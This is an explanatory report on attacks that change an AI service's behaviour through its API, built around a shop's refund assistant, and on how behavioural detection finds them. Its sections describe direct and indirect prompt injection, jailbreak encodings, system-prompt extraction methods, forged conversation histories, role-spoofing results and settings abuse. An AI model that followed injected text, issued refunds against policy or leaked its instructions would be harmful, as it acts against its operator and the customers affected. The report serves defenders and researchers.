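# Attacks that change an AI service's behaviour through its API, and how behavioural detection finds them

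## What an AI API receives and what counts as a logic attack

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another and receive replies. An AI API gives programs this access to an AI model or an application built on one. Companies use AI APIs to add language models to customer support, search, coding tools and office software. Many attacks on web services, including AI APIs, send data that a component then runs as code. Other attacks on AI APIs use technically valid requests from a logged-in user that contain only ordinary text but lead the service to do something its operator (the company running it) did not want. Because a single request often looks harmless, behavioural threat detection tries to find these attacks by comparing what callers, models and tools do with what is normal or permitted.

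Suppose an online shop has a support assistant. Customers type questions into a chat window, and a large language model (LLM) writes the replies. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The shop has connected the model to one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds. Shop policy allows refunds only for goods the customer has sent back. The assistant is a simple agent because the model runs in a loop in which it can call these tools and act on the results.

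### The parts of a request

Two interfaces carry the traffic. A customer's browser sends the typed message to the shop's own server. The shop's server builds a much larger request around it and sends that to the company hosting the model. The larger request usually has these parts:

| Part | In the support assistant | Does the model read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The shop's secret key, by which the host knows whom to bill | No |
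| Model name | The model and version that the shop has chosen | No |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words), a limit on length | No |
| System prompt | The shop's standing instructions, including the refund policy | Yes |
| Tool definitions | Name, purpose and arguments of the lookup and refund tools | Yes |
| Messages | The conversation so far, each message labelled with a role such as user or assistant | Yes |
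| Fetched content | Order records, delivery notes and help pages that the shop's software adds | Yes |

The host's server combines everything marked "yes" into one string. It writes out the system prompt and the tool descriptions, appends the messages in order, and adds markers to show where the operator's text ends and a user's begins. The order and the markers differ from model to model. A tokenizer then splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The model takes this list of numbers and computes a probability for every possible next token. The server picks one according to the sampling settings and adds it to the end of the list. These two steps repeat until the server picks an end-of-turn marker.

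The model produces a tool call in the same way. If a customer asks where a parcel is, the model writes the name of the lookup tool and an order number in a fixed format. The host passes this back to the shop as a structured request. The shop's software looks up the order, appends the record to the messages and sends the conversation again. Answering the customer's question therefore takes at least two requests to the API, and the second repeats nearly everything in the first. The shop's software, not the model, accesses the order database and the refund system, and it can reject a tool call.

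Because all this text is joined into one sequence, data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of LLM applications to this in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. Developers train models to give the operator's text more weight than a customer's message or a fetched page, but this is a learned tendency that no part of the server enforces. Vassilev and colleagues list such training among the defences, but judged in March 2025 that models remained highly vulnerable to users who try to override the operator's instructions. Models have changed since then, but the advice to developers is no less cautious. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used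 lists of software risks, told developers to assume that text will sooner or later get past the model's instruction boundary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

The parts of an API call that the model does not read can still help an attacker. Some APIs let callers raise the temperature or make particular tokens more or less likely, and some return token probabilities along with the text. Vassilev and colleagues note that restricting these options makes some attacks less effective but also limits legitimate users who want them.

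A detector's position in this chain determines what it can count. The host receives the same shop key with every request, so ten thousand customers look like one caller unless the shop passes on some identifier. The shop can tell its customers apart, and it also knows which orders were actually returned to the warehouse.

### A definition, and where it stops

In this report, a logic attack is valid-looking input that makes an AI service act against its operator's intent without exploiting a flaw in how software parses or executes code. No standards body has adopted the term. It borrows from "business logic abuse", which in API security means using a service's legitimate functions to harm its owner. For example, an online shop could lose money because its checkout accepts the same discount code twenty times. Each request is correctly formed, but no programmer wrote a rule against reusing the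 code.

The borrowed term does not fit perfectly. The checkout's logic is code, and a programmer who finds the gap can close it with one more rule. Part of the support assistant's logic is a paragraph of English in the system prompt, which the model applies by predicting text. A customer who plausibly claims that the warehouse has already confirmed a return may get the refund. In that case, the system prompt already contained the necessary policy, but the model did not follow it.

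People in the field disagree about how much of this is new. Akamai's *Apps, APIs, and DDoS 2026* (2026), a report from a company that delivers and protects web traffic, treats AI endpoints as ordinary APIs and prompts as one more kind of input. It warns against neglecting access control and rate limits in favour of narrow AI-specific fixes. OWASP's *Input threats*, a page of its guide to AI security, says monitoring also has to cover the model's behaviour and the meaning of inputs and outputs, as well as system events. Akamai's approach largely handles the refund case, because the customer's story makes no difference if the refund tool itself checks the warehouse record. But that check doesn't stop the assistant from promising compensation that the shop never approved, because the reply itself does the harm.

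Copying a model and running up its bill are familiar abuses of AI APIs, but they generally fall outside the definition because they don't change how the service responds. Someone who sends the assistant fifty thousand questions to train a rival model on the answers gets fifty thousand proper answers. OWASP lists both abuses next to prompt injection because all three work through crafted input to a running system. One kind of cost attack does meet the definition. Vassilev and colleagues describe planted text that tells a model to carry out a long task before it answers, which raises the bill by making the model do something nobody at the shop asked for. Tampering with training data is also outside the definition, because the attacker has finished before the request arrives.

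### What the standard catalogues call it

A defender who reads threat reports or buys a product will meet other names. Three organisations maintain the catalogues that most vendors cite: OWASP, NIST and MITRE, a US non-profit whose ATLAS knowledge base records the tactics and techniques of attackers against AI systems. The nearest entries for four things that could go wrong at the shop are these:

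| At the shop | OWASP, LLM applications (2026) | OWASP, agents (2026) | NIST (2025) | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's message overrides the refund policy | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack | Prompt Injection, NISTAML.018 | LLM Prompt Injection, direct |
| Text in a fetched record overrides it | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack | Indirect Prompt Injection, NISTAML.015 | LLM Prompt Injection, indirect |
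| The assistant refunds goods that never came back | Excessive Agency | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Integrity Violation, NISTAML.02 | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| The assistant reveals its system prompt | Hidden Context Exposure | No close entry | Prompt Extraction, NISTAML.035 | Extract LLM System Prompt |

The matches are approximate, partly because the catalogues sort different things. OWASP's lists mix attacks with weaknesses. Prompt injection is an attack, whereas excessive agency is a weakness in which the operator has given the system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, according to SC Media's summary of the 2026 edition in an article produced with OWASP's own project. The refund in the third row depends on both. NIST groups attacks first by the attacker's goal, so the same technique appears under several headings. Prompt injection counts as an integrity violation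 if it makes the assistant pursue the attacker's aim instead of the shop's, and as misuse if it gets round restrictions meant to stop harmful output. Most people call the second case a jailbreak.

A logic attack also differs from prompt injection in that it must be deliberate. Under OWASP's 2026 wording, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection covers input from legitimate as well as malicious users, so long as it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. On that reading, a customer who confuses the assistant by accident has injected a prompt. A detector that sees only the traffic may not be able to tell deliberate attacks from accidents.

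OWASP (2026) dates the current LLM list August 3, 2026. According to the software vendor Respan, a companion list, also labelled 2026, covers agents, where the model acts with tools and memory rather than serving as a component. Respan adds that OWASP advises reading both lists because many incidents fall on the boundary between them, as the support assistant does. Prompt injection ranks first on the LLM list for the third year running, but that rank reflects practitioners' judgement. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP as admitting that injection would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injection, so that few clean cases reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were less common than practitioners fear.

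OWASP's separate list for APIs in general was last updated in 2023, and none of its entries mentions language models. The entry closest to business logic abuse is API6, Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows. API10, Unsafe Consumption of APIs, covers software that trusts what another service sends it. An assistant that reads a fetched record is in roughly the same position.

ATLAS changes fastest. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from a security vendor, lists prompt injection as AML.T0051, with direct and indirect forms. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added a triggered form and renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a move to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one collaborative project. A vendor that claims its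 product covers ATLAS should therefore state which release it covers.

### Three things called behavioural detection

Vendors and researchers use "behavioural" for three kinds of monitoring, which use different data and catch different attacks. The first monitors the caller, tracking how often an account sends requests, at what hours, in what order, and how similar its questions are. The second checks the model's responses for signs such as a reply that repeats the system prompt or differs from how the assistant normally answers. The third monitors the agent's actions, tracking which tools it calls, with what arguments and after what other steps. OWASP's monitoring guidance covers all three and recommends logging each agent tool call with its arguments, the identity behind it and whether a person approved it.

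In the earlier example of the invented warehouse confirmation, a monitor that watches callers would record one account holding one conversation of ordinary length. A monitor that watches responses would record a polite sentence saying that the refund is on its way, like hundreds of others that day. Only the assistant's actions would look odd, and only if the monitor could compare the refund call with the returns record. If a different customer spends an evening trying four hundred phrasings of a request for the system prompt, and the assistant refuses them all, it has taken no action and disclosed nothing. The main evidence is then the caller's pattern of requests. Buyers of a product marketed as behavioural detection therefore need to know which of these it watches: callers, responses or actions.

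### Akamai's figures, and how to score a detector

In this area, vendors and journalists are most likely to quote a statistic about callers' behaviour. Akamai reported in March 2026 that "behavior threats" made up 61.18% of the API attacks it detected in 2025, up from 30.01% in 2024. Conventional web attacks, such as SQL injection, made up the rest. Akamai describes behavior threats as unauthorised workflows and abnormal activity, and concludes that attackers are moving away from familiar exploits.

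These percentages cover APIs of every kind, and Akamai does not report separately on those with an AI model behind them. They come from Akamai's own API security platform, a type of product Akamai recommends, so they describe only its customers and use its categories. The percentages are shares of detected attacks, although Help Net Security's *Your APIs are under siege, and attackers are just getting warmed up* describes behaviour-based threats as accounting for a larger share of API traffic, most of which is not an attack.

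Akamai's daily attack counts also complicate its conclusion. The average enterprise on the platform saw 121 API attacks a day in 2024 and 258 in 2025. If the percentages apply to those totals, behavioural attacks would have risen from about 36 a day to about 158, and conventional ones from about 85 to about 100, which suggests that attackers did not move away from conventional methods such as SQL injection. Some of the increase may be real, but some may come from the platform flagging more kinds of behaviour or from a change in its customers. The published shares are not enough to separate these causes.

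The shares also don't show how well the platform detects attacks. Three measures of detection performance are used for that, and all of them require cases already known to be attacks or benign. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen benign case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Akamai's 61.18% is a proportion of what the platform flagged, so it excludes the attacks the platform missed.

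## The kinds of input that change how an AI service responds

To measure recall, the share of attacks that detection finds, a defender needs known attacks to test against. Attacks on an AI API differ mainly in which part of the request the attacker writes. In a shop's chat assistant, for example, a customer writes the latest message, while a stranger may have written a product review that the shop's software fetches. Someone who edits the traffic from their own browser may be able to rewrite the assistant's earlier replies or its instructions. Each kind of attack leaves evidence in a different place, sometimes under the name of a customer who did nothing wrong.

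### The user's own text

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions that conflict with the operator's. A customer might tell a support assistant that the refund policy changed this morning, or that a supervisor has taken over the chat. Both the operator's policy and the customer's message influence the reply, and training doesn't always make the model give the policy more weight, so the customer's story can make the wrong reply more likely than the right one. OWASP likens the attack to social engineering.

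A jailbreak instead targets the refusals that the developer trained into the model, whatever the shop's system prompt contains. OWASP gives two reasons why jailbreaks succeed. First, the developer rewards both helpful answers and refusals during training, and presenting a request as part of a role or a story can make the model favour helping. Second, safety training covers less ground than the rest of the training. A model learns to read base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), rare languages and bad spelling from the huge body of text it first trains on. It gets far fewer examples of refusals in those forms, so it may answer an encoded request that it would refuse in plain English.

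Disguised text can also get past filters in front of the model. A filter that looks for a forbidden word compares characters. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look the same on a screen but are different characters, so a word spelt with the wrong one no longer matches, though the model can often still read it. Instructions can also be hidden in images. In one of OWASP's examples, a helpdesk user types a message about an ordinary problem and uploads a screenshot with faint instructions in it. A filter that checks only typed text misses those instructions.

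In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) collected ways of making an assistant reveal its system prompt. The simplest was to ask for it. Others told the model to disregard earlier instructions, put a long run of repeated characters between the system prompt and the request, or swapped letters for similar-looking symbols. Another told the model to begin its reply with words of agreement, which works because a model is unlikely to refuse right after an enthusiastic yes. They combined these techniques into 11 types and kept 1,000 working examples of each. The examples don't show how often such attempts succeed, because the researchers discarded prompts that failed. Their test application was also easy to attack, since its system prompt never told the model to keep anything secret.

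A vulnerability record from November 2026 describes the same attack on a product, OpsTree REMS. Any logged-in user could obtain the hidden system prompt by sending suitable text to the API endpoint of the product's chat assistant. The record is in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, with an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that notes a proof of concept rather than active exploitation. At the shop, this attack would give a customer the exact wording of the refund policy, which would help them write the next message. CIRCL's database links only 29 vulnerabilities to this type of weakness, but such databases mainly cover products that many organisations install, so a flaw in one shop's own assistant would probably never appear there.

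In direct injection, the attacker puts the hostile text in a user message, which ties it to the account that sent it. If the attacker encodes the text, the message contains an odd mix of characters. A false claim in polite English leaves no such sign, so the shop running the assistant learns more from what the assistant did next than from the message.

### Text that the software fetches

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the assistant reads while serving someone else. At the shop, this could be a product review, a help page, an email attached to a complaint or the delivery note on an order. The shop's software adds the text to the conversation, and the model may follow the instructions as though they came from the customer or the shop.

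Planted instructions give the attacker the victim's access. A customer who attacks the assistant directly can usually reach only their own orders. Instructions planted in a review take effect in another customer's conversation, where the lookup tool returns that customer's records. The instructions might lead the assistant to put the customer's address into a link that sends it to the attacker. OWASP adds that planted text can stay in a document store and reappear in later sessions, and that an agent with few permissions may pass the planted request to one with more.

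In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that arrived by email (quoted in Willison, 2025). The email contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context. It repeated them under headings about everyday office matters, such as staff onboarding and leave, so an assistant that searches a mailbox for text resembling an employee's question could fetch them when any of those subjects came up.

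GCVE's database page *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes a February 2025 record for GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks. The record doesn't include the location of the injected text. The attack most likely relies on text planted where an authorised user's assistant would read it, but a direct attack would also fit the description. GCVE also lists an October 2026 GitLab record for the same weakness.

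Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports seven weaknesses and attack techniques in ChatGPT. GPT-5 was ChatGPT's latest model at the time. They include indirect injections that could expose a user's chat history and stored memories. In one scenario, the victim only has to ask ChatGPT a question. Tenable sells security products, and its findings describe what its researchers could do rather than actual criminal attacks.

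The customer's message in the logs is normal. The hostile text arrives in the next request, when the shop's software sends the tool result to the host, so a detector that scans only user messages misses it. The attacker may never have called the API, so blocking the account in the log would punish the victim. To find the source, the shop needs to know which document its software fetched and who last changed it.

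Fetched content can mislead an assistant without containing any instructions. OWASP describes tool responses that are valid in form but carry false values. If a courier's tracking service reports that a parcel has gone back to the warehouse when it hasn't, the assistant reads the record correctly and issues the refund. A detector that looks for hostile instructions will miss this, because the response contains none and the assistant's mistake was to trust it.

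### The structure of the conversation

A chat template joins the messages in a conversation and marks their roles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, includes a typical template that stops with an error if the roles fail to alternate. The template cannot check whether the assistant wrote the turns labelled as its own.

Many AI APIs keep no memory between requests, so the client sends the whole conversation history each time and can change it. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) describes an attack that requires only this ability. The attacker inserts an invented assistant turn that touches on a forbidden subject and offers to say more, followed by a user turn that accepts the offer. The roles alternate as they should, and the model continues a conversation in which it appears to have already agreed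 to discuss the subject.

Microsoft tested altered conversation histories with 11 sensitive tasks on models including Claude, GPT, Llama and Gemini. The attack worked against most leading systems. Microsoft allowed up to five attempts per task and counted the task as a success if any attempt worked, which favours the attacker. The models tested, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are now old. The attack may work less well on newer models, but they still can't verify the history when the API is stateless. Microsoft recommends that providers store the conversation on the server, as ChatGPT and its own Copilot do, or sign it cryptographically so that the server can detect changes.

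Willing (2025), in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, reports that Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners got altered text past the content check on the train operator's chatbot in a test. The website sent the full conversation with every turn, and messages could carry a signature showing that they had passed the check, but the server verified only the latest one. Donald ended with a harmless message and rewrote an earlier one in his browser, and the altered text went straight to the model. He obtained the model's name and the system prompt, and got the chatbot to return HTML of his choosing, which the chat window displayed as part of the page. Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, although Donald wrote that he did not know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

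People disagree about how serious these findings are. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that information stayed protected behind logins. An employee of Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI applications, objected on the blog mldangelo that Pen Test Partners had shown no access to other people's data and no unauthorised action. That is a fair point about the harm, but the test still showed that edited history can change what a chatbot does, and the support assistant has a refund tool. A customer could insert a turn in which the assistant confirms that the warehouse has the goods, then ask for the refund it seems to have promised.

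Keeping the history on the server helps only if the server also checks who may use it. Open WebUI, a chat platform that organisations run on their own machines, has had two flaws of this kind. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45349* describes how, before version 0.9.0, a user could continue someone else's conversation by sending its chat ID with their own key. *CVE-2026-59714* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a later flaw that let any logged-in user overwrite a message in a private channel through a chat request. Both flaws are missing permission checks and don't depend on the model misreading its input, but they can have the same result as a forged history because the conversation then contains words that its legitimate participants never wrote.

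An attacker who can't edit the message list can imitate the template's role markers inside ordinary text. Modern templates use special tokens for the real markers, and if a web page contains the same characters, the tokenizer breaks them into ordinary tokens. A model could therefore always identify the speaker by finding the most recent special token and reading the role after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a two-layer network could apply this rule, yet the models tested don't reliably do so. They also rely on text that resembles a marker and on style, since short commands usually come from users and structured data from tools. These shortcuts are almost always right in training, so training does little to replace them with the rule that would still work under attack.

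Edelman and colleagues tested models by planting a fake user message, with imitation markers, in a tool's output. In the simpler of two tests, the planted task came from the same pool as the genuine ones, such as managing a calendar or forwarding an email, so the model had no reason to refuse the task itself. Every model carried out the planted task more than 95% of the time except Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%.

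The other test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection in which some of the planted tasks are plainly malicious. Models refuse part of these even when the user asks, so Edelman and colleagues measured how often each model obeyed the same request from the real user and from the planted message (figures rounded):

| Model | Obeyed the real user | Obeyed the planted message | Second rate as a share of the first |
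|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 30% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 45% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 48% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 22% | 63% |

For four of the six models, it made little difference whether the request came from the user or from tool output. The newer Claude Opus 5 was worse than Opus 4.8 at telling the two apart. The set-up favoured the attacker, who could insert any characters, whereas some real tools remove or escape text that looks like a marker. In a small-scale model, Edelman and colleagues found that training against injections that imitate a user's style made the model more susceptible to fake structure. This may explain why models that resist many other injections are still vulnerable to this attack.

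These results qualify a common explanation of prompt injection. Willison holds that language models cannot take account of where tokens came from once they process them. According to Edelman and colleagues, the input contains enough information to identify the speaker, but models fail to use it consistently. If so, better training might help models use it more consistently, at least for forged roles.

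Real special tokens are more dangerous than imitations in ordinary text if a server lets them through. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) compares forged turns made with real special tokens against the same characters split into ordinary text. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1, the advantage of real tokens changed by no more than 3 percentage points when the forged turn claimed to come from the user instead of the system. For GLM-4.5 it shrank by 25 points, because the ordinary-text version succeeded 35.8% of the time when it imitated a user turn but only 11.4% when it imitated a system turn. A filter that checks only for fake system messages would therefore miss the more successful kind of ordinary-text forgery on GLM-4.5.

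Unlike imitation markers, an edited history usually isn't visible in the text of a single request, because the message list is well formed and every turn can read naturally. The shop can find the change by comparing the history with its own copy of what the assistant wrote. Such a comparison is less conclusive for the company hosting the model, because developers often shorten or summarise old turns for good reasons.

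### Settings and definitions

Customers should never control certain fields, including the system prompt, the tool definitions, the required output format and the sampling settings. An attacker can control these fields when a developer lets the browser supply them or builds them from text the user typed.

Suppose the shop puts each customer's display name into the system prompt so that the assistant can greet people. A customer who enters a sentence instead of a name has then written part of the operator's instructions, and the model's training to put the operator first helps the attacker. GitHub's documentation for CodeQL, its tool for finding flaws in source code, warns of a similar risk with tool descriptions. At the shop, an attacker could tamper with the refund tool's description to tell the model that the tool needs no proof of return.

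Vercel's AI SDK is a JavaScript library for building AI applications. According to a 2026 advisory from the security vendor Aikido, versions up to 6.0.169 silently accepted system messages in the list that the caller supplied. If an application forwarded a browser's input directly into that list, a user could add a system message that overrode the developer's own. Aikido rates the risk as medium and lists version 6.0.170 as the fix. Vercel's changelog shows that this version added an option to control such messages and a warning by default. The warning doesn't block the messages, so an application could presumably remain exposed if its developer upgraded but ignored it. For the library's agent class, Vercel's *ai@6.0.188* describes a stricter default that rejects system messages unless the developer allows them.

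On some servers, a caller can prevent the model from refusing by restricting its output format. These servers exclude every token that wouldn't fit the format, so if a caller requires a single field called "approved" and permits only the value "yes", the model cannot write a refusal, whatever its instructions. OWASP also lists requests for unusual formats as a form of direct injection, because a filter may not recognise forbidden content in a new layout.

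Temperature has a less direct effect. The model gives each possible token a score *z*, and the server converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Take a simplified case with two possible continuations, a refusal with a probability of 99% and agreement with 1%, at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the odds against agreement fall from 99 to 1 to the square root of that, about 10 to 1, and its probability rises to about 9%. An attacker who keeps retrying would need 11 attempts on average instead of 100. A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and high temperatures also produce more nonsense, so the benefit is less certain in practice. Token bias, an option in some APIs, acts more directly by adding a number to the score of a chosen token. A caller can use it to suppress the words with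 which refusals usually begin.

Misuse of these fields is often easy to see. If the shop's website never sends a temperature or a system message, someone has altered any request that contains either one. Misuse of the display name is harder to catch because the shop's own server adds that field to the system prompt, so only its content is wrong.

### Images and other numerical inputs

Many AI APIs return a label or a score instead of text. Suppose the shop asks customers for photographs of damaged goods and uses a vision model to decide whether the damage qualifies for a refund. An attacker can slightly alter a photograph of an intact product so that the model reports damage. The altered image is an adversarial example, and OWASP calls the attack evasion. Unlike prompt injection, evasion manipulates data without giving the model instructions.

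A simple classifier shows why small changes can be enough. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and approves the claim if the total is above zero. The attacker makes a pixel slightly brighter where its weight is positive and slightly darker where it is negative. If each pixel changes by ε, the total rises by

ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

Suppose an image has a million pixels and the average absolute weight is 0.0001. Changing every pixel by one step on a 256-level scale, in whichever direction raises the total, adds 100 to it. Few people would notice the change to the image. If the weights are similar in size, random changes of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.1, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. Real vision models are more complicated, but around a particular image they often behave enough like this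 one for the method to work.

OWASP also describes patches, which are visible but innocent-looking changes to one area of an image, such as a sticker on the product. Text classifiers are vulnerable in the same way, since altering a few words can get a message past a spam filter. A detector that scores prompts as malicious or benign is also a classifier, so attackers can use evasion against it as well as against the service.

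The attacker first has to find an input change that works. OWASP estimates that this takes thousands of queries without knowledge of the model's internals and roughly a tenth as many with full knowledge. Patches take tens of queries. An attacker who searches on a similar model can find a change without querying the target. These figures are rules of thumb for planning, not measurements of a particular service.

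The altered photograph is a valid file of normal size, so a single request may show nothing unusual. An attacker who searches for the right alteration through the shop's API sends it a long run of nearly identical images, but one who searches on another model leaves no trace there. When a language model reads images, they can also carry instructions, either as hidden text or through pixels adjusted to steer its reply. In that case the defender has to consider both prompt injection and evasion.

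### Series of requests

Attackers can spread any of these methods over several requests. They can split a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless, steer a conversation towards it in small steps, or send variants of a request until one works. OWASP warns that an agent may refuse in the first turn and comply by the tenth, even though a check on each request finds nothing wrong. The evidence is in how the requests relate, so a detector needs a record of earlier ones to find it.

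### The classes compared

The last column assumes a detector that can read every part of the request, including fetched content and settings.

| Class | Field the attacker controls | Effect on the service | Visible trace | Is one request enough to see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection and jailbreaks | The user's message or upload | Breaks the operator's rules or the model's trained refusals | Conflicting instructions, encoded text or odd characters; a plausible lie leaves none of these | Often, but not for a plausible lie |
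| Indirect injection | Documents, emails, web pages, tool results | Acts for the attacker with the victim's access | Instructions in fetched text, under an innocent user's account | Often, if the detector checks the request that carries the fetched text |
| Forged conversation structure | Earlier turns, roles, markers, conversation IDs | Treats invented statements or commands as genuine | Imitation markers, or a history that differs from the server's copy | Yes for markers; an edited history needs an earlier record |
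| Settings and definitions | System prompt, tool descriptions, output format, sampling settings | Changes the rules or makes a refusal less likely | A field that the client should not send, or unexpected text in a permitted one | Usually, if the permitted fields and values are known |
| Adversarial examples | Pixels, sound, figures or wording sent to a classifier | Flips a label or score | Near-identical inputs during the search; often none in the finished input | Seldom |
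| Series of requests | Any of these fields, over time | Reaches a result that the service would refuse in one step | Related requests, gradual changes of subject, repeated attempts | No |

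## How these attacks differ from conventional injection, and what ordinary rules still stop

Prompt injection got its name in 2022 from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language programs use to read and change database records. Developers have a reliable fix for SQL injection, but there is no equivalent for the text inside a prompt. Several older rules still work on the rest of the request and on the tools.

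### One shop, two attacks

Suppose the shop also has an order-search page, which a programmer wrote years before the assistant. It takes the order number that a customer types and pastes it into an SQL command. A dishonest customer could attack either the page or the assistant:

| Step | SQL injection on the search page | Prompt injection on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker types | An order number, a quotation mark and a condition that is always true | A polite claim that the warehouse has confirmed a return |
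| The shop's software | Pastes the input into an SQL command | Adds the message to the conversation, after the refund policy |
| The result goes to | A parser, which applies a fixed grammar | A model, which computes probabilities for the next token |
| What goes wrong | The quotation mark ends the value, so the parser reads the condition as part of the command | The claim outweighs the policy, so the model calls the refund tool |
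| The outcome | The database returns every customer's orders | The shop pays for goods it never got back |

A parameterised query prevents the SQL attack by making the database parse the command before adding the customer's input. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the order number belongs. The database parses this as an instruction to compare one column with a value that it doesn't have yet. It then puts in what the customer typed, but because parsing is over, the quotation mark is just another character. The database looks for an order whose number is that whole string and finds none. The program doesn't have to recognise the input as an attack, so rewording the input doesn't help the attacker.

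The shop wouldn't get the same protection by leaving a placeholder in its prompt and filling it with the customer's message later. The model has no parsing stage that finishes before the message arrives, and the role markers around the message don't guarantee how the model will treat it. The message also has to affect what the assistant does, or the assistant would be useless. For example, "I sent the lamp back on Tuesday, please refund it" contains both information and a request.

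*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to grammar. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from other text. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper cites measurements by Zverev and others in which neither prompting nor further training reliably produced this separation.

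### The confusable deputy

The best-known argument against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, says he has met many security professionals who assume the two attacks are alike. He calls this assumption dangerous because it leads them to expect a complete fix. A database engine handles data and instructions differently, so a developer can enforce the difference, but a language model only ever predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prefer instructions, or mark which text is data, but the underlying technology still has no such distinction.

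David C instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. The support assistant fits this description because it can issue refunds and the customer can't. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose authority it is using. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose risk the operator can reduce but not remove. An operator should therefore assume that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model can call, and ask what the worst result would be. He suggests that if the business couldn't tolerate that result, the task may not suit a language model.

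Narisetty and colleagues quote figures from Anthropic that fit this view. In coding tasks, attackers who adapted their injections got past Claude Opus 4.5, which is now several releases old, in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed over 99% of the time, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts still raised the success rate, which they would not do against a correctly parameterised value.

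The next-token argument does not prove that prompt injection can never be fully mitigated, however, and David C writes only that it may never be. The role-spoofing results of Edelman and colleagues suggest that better training might still make the assistant harder to fool. But the shop could only test how often the assistant fails, whereas the order of operations in a parameterised query rules the failure out.

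### The case for the fundamentals

Akamai's report of March 2026 appears to take the opposite view. One of its security strategists writes that "prompt input is still input" and that systems misbehave when nobody validates or constrains it. Output needs the same checks, because it can leak data or reach another program that accepts it unchecked. Gakh and Bahsi also call prompt injection "conceptually the same" as traditional injection.

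Gakh and Bahsi agree with David C about the remedy, though. They say that separating code from data doesn't work well here, because both are written in ordinary language. Narisetty and colleagues also group prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting (where a web page runs code that a visitor supplied). They argue that developers solved each of the older problems by changing the structure of the system so that data could no longer act as a command, not by getting better at recognising attacks.

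David C is right about the text that the model reads. The shop can check that a message has fewer than 2,000 characters, but no input rule can establish whether the warehouse confirmed a return. Akamai's claim that AI reinforces old weaknesses rather than creating new ones is hard to reconcile with an attack in which every character is valid. But it is right about everything around that text, such as who may call the API, which fields a caller may set and what a tool will do when the model calls it. David C also favours fixed, non-AI limits on a system's actions over attempts to keep malicious text out, and those limits are largely the fundamentals that Akamai recommends.

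### Why attack signatures miss a paraphrase

Many companies already run a web application firewall (WAF) in front of their APIs, which checks requests mainly against signatures, or patterns taken from known attacks. Signatures are of some use against SQL injection because the attacker's input has to become valid SQL, so it needs keywords, quotation marks or comment signs that wouldn't appear in ordinary input such as an order number. Prompt injection doesn't require any particular words. A customer can tell the assistant to ignore its policy, say that the policy changed this morning, or ask what a more generous colleague would do.

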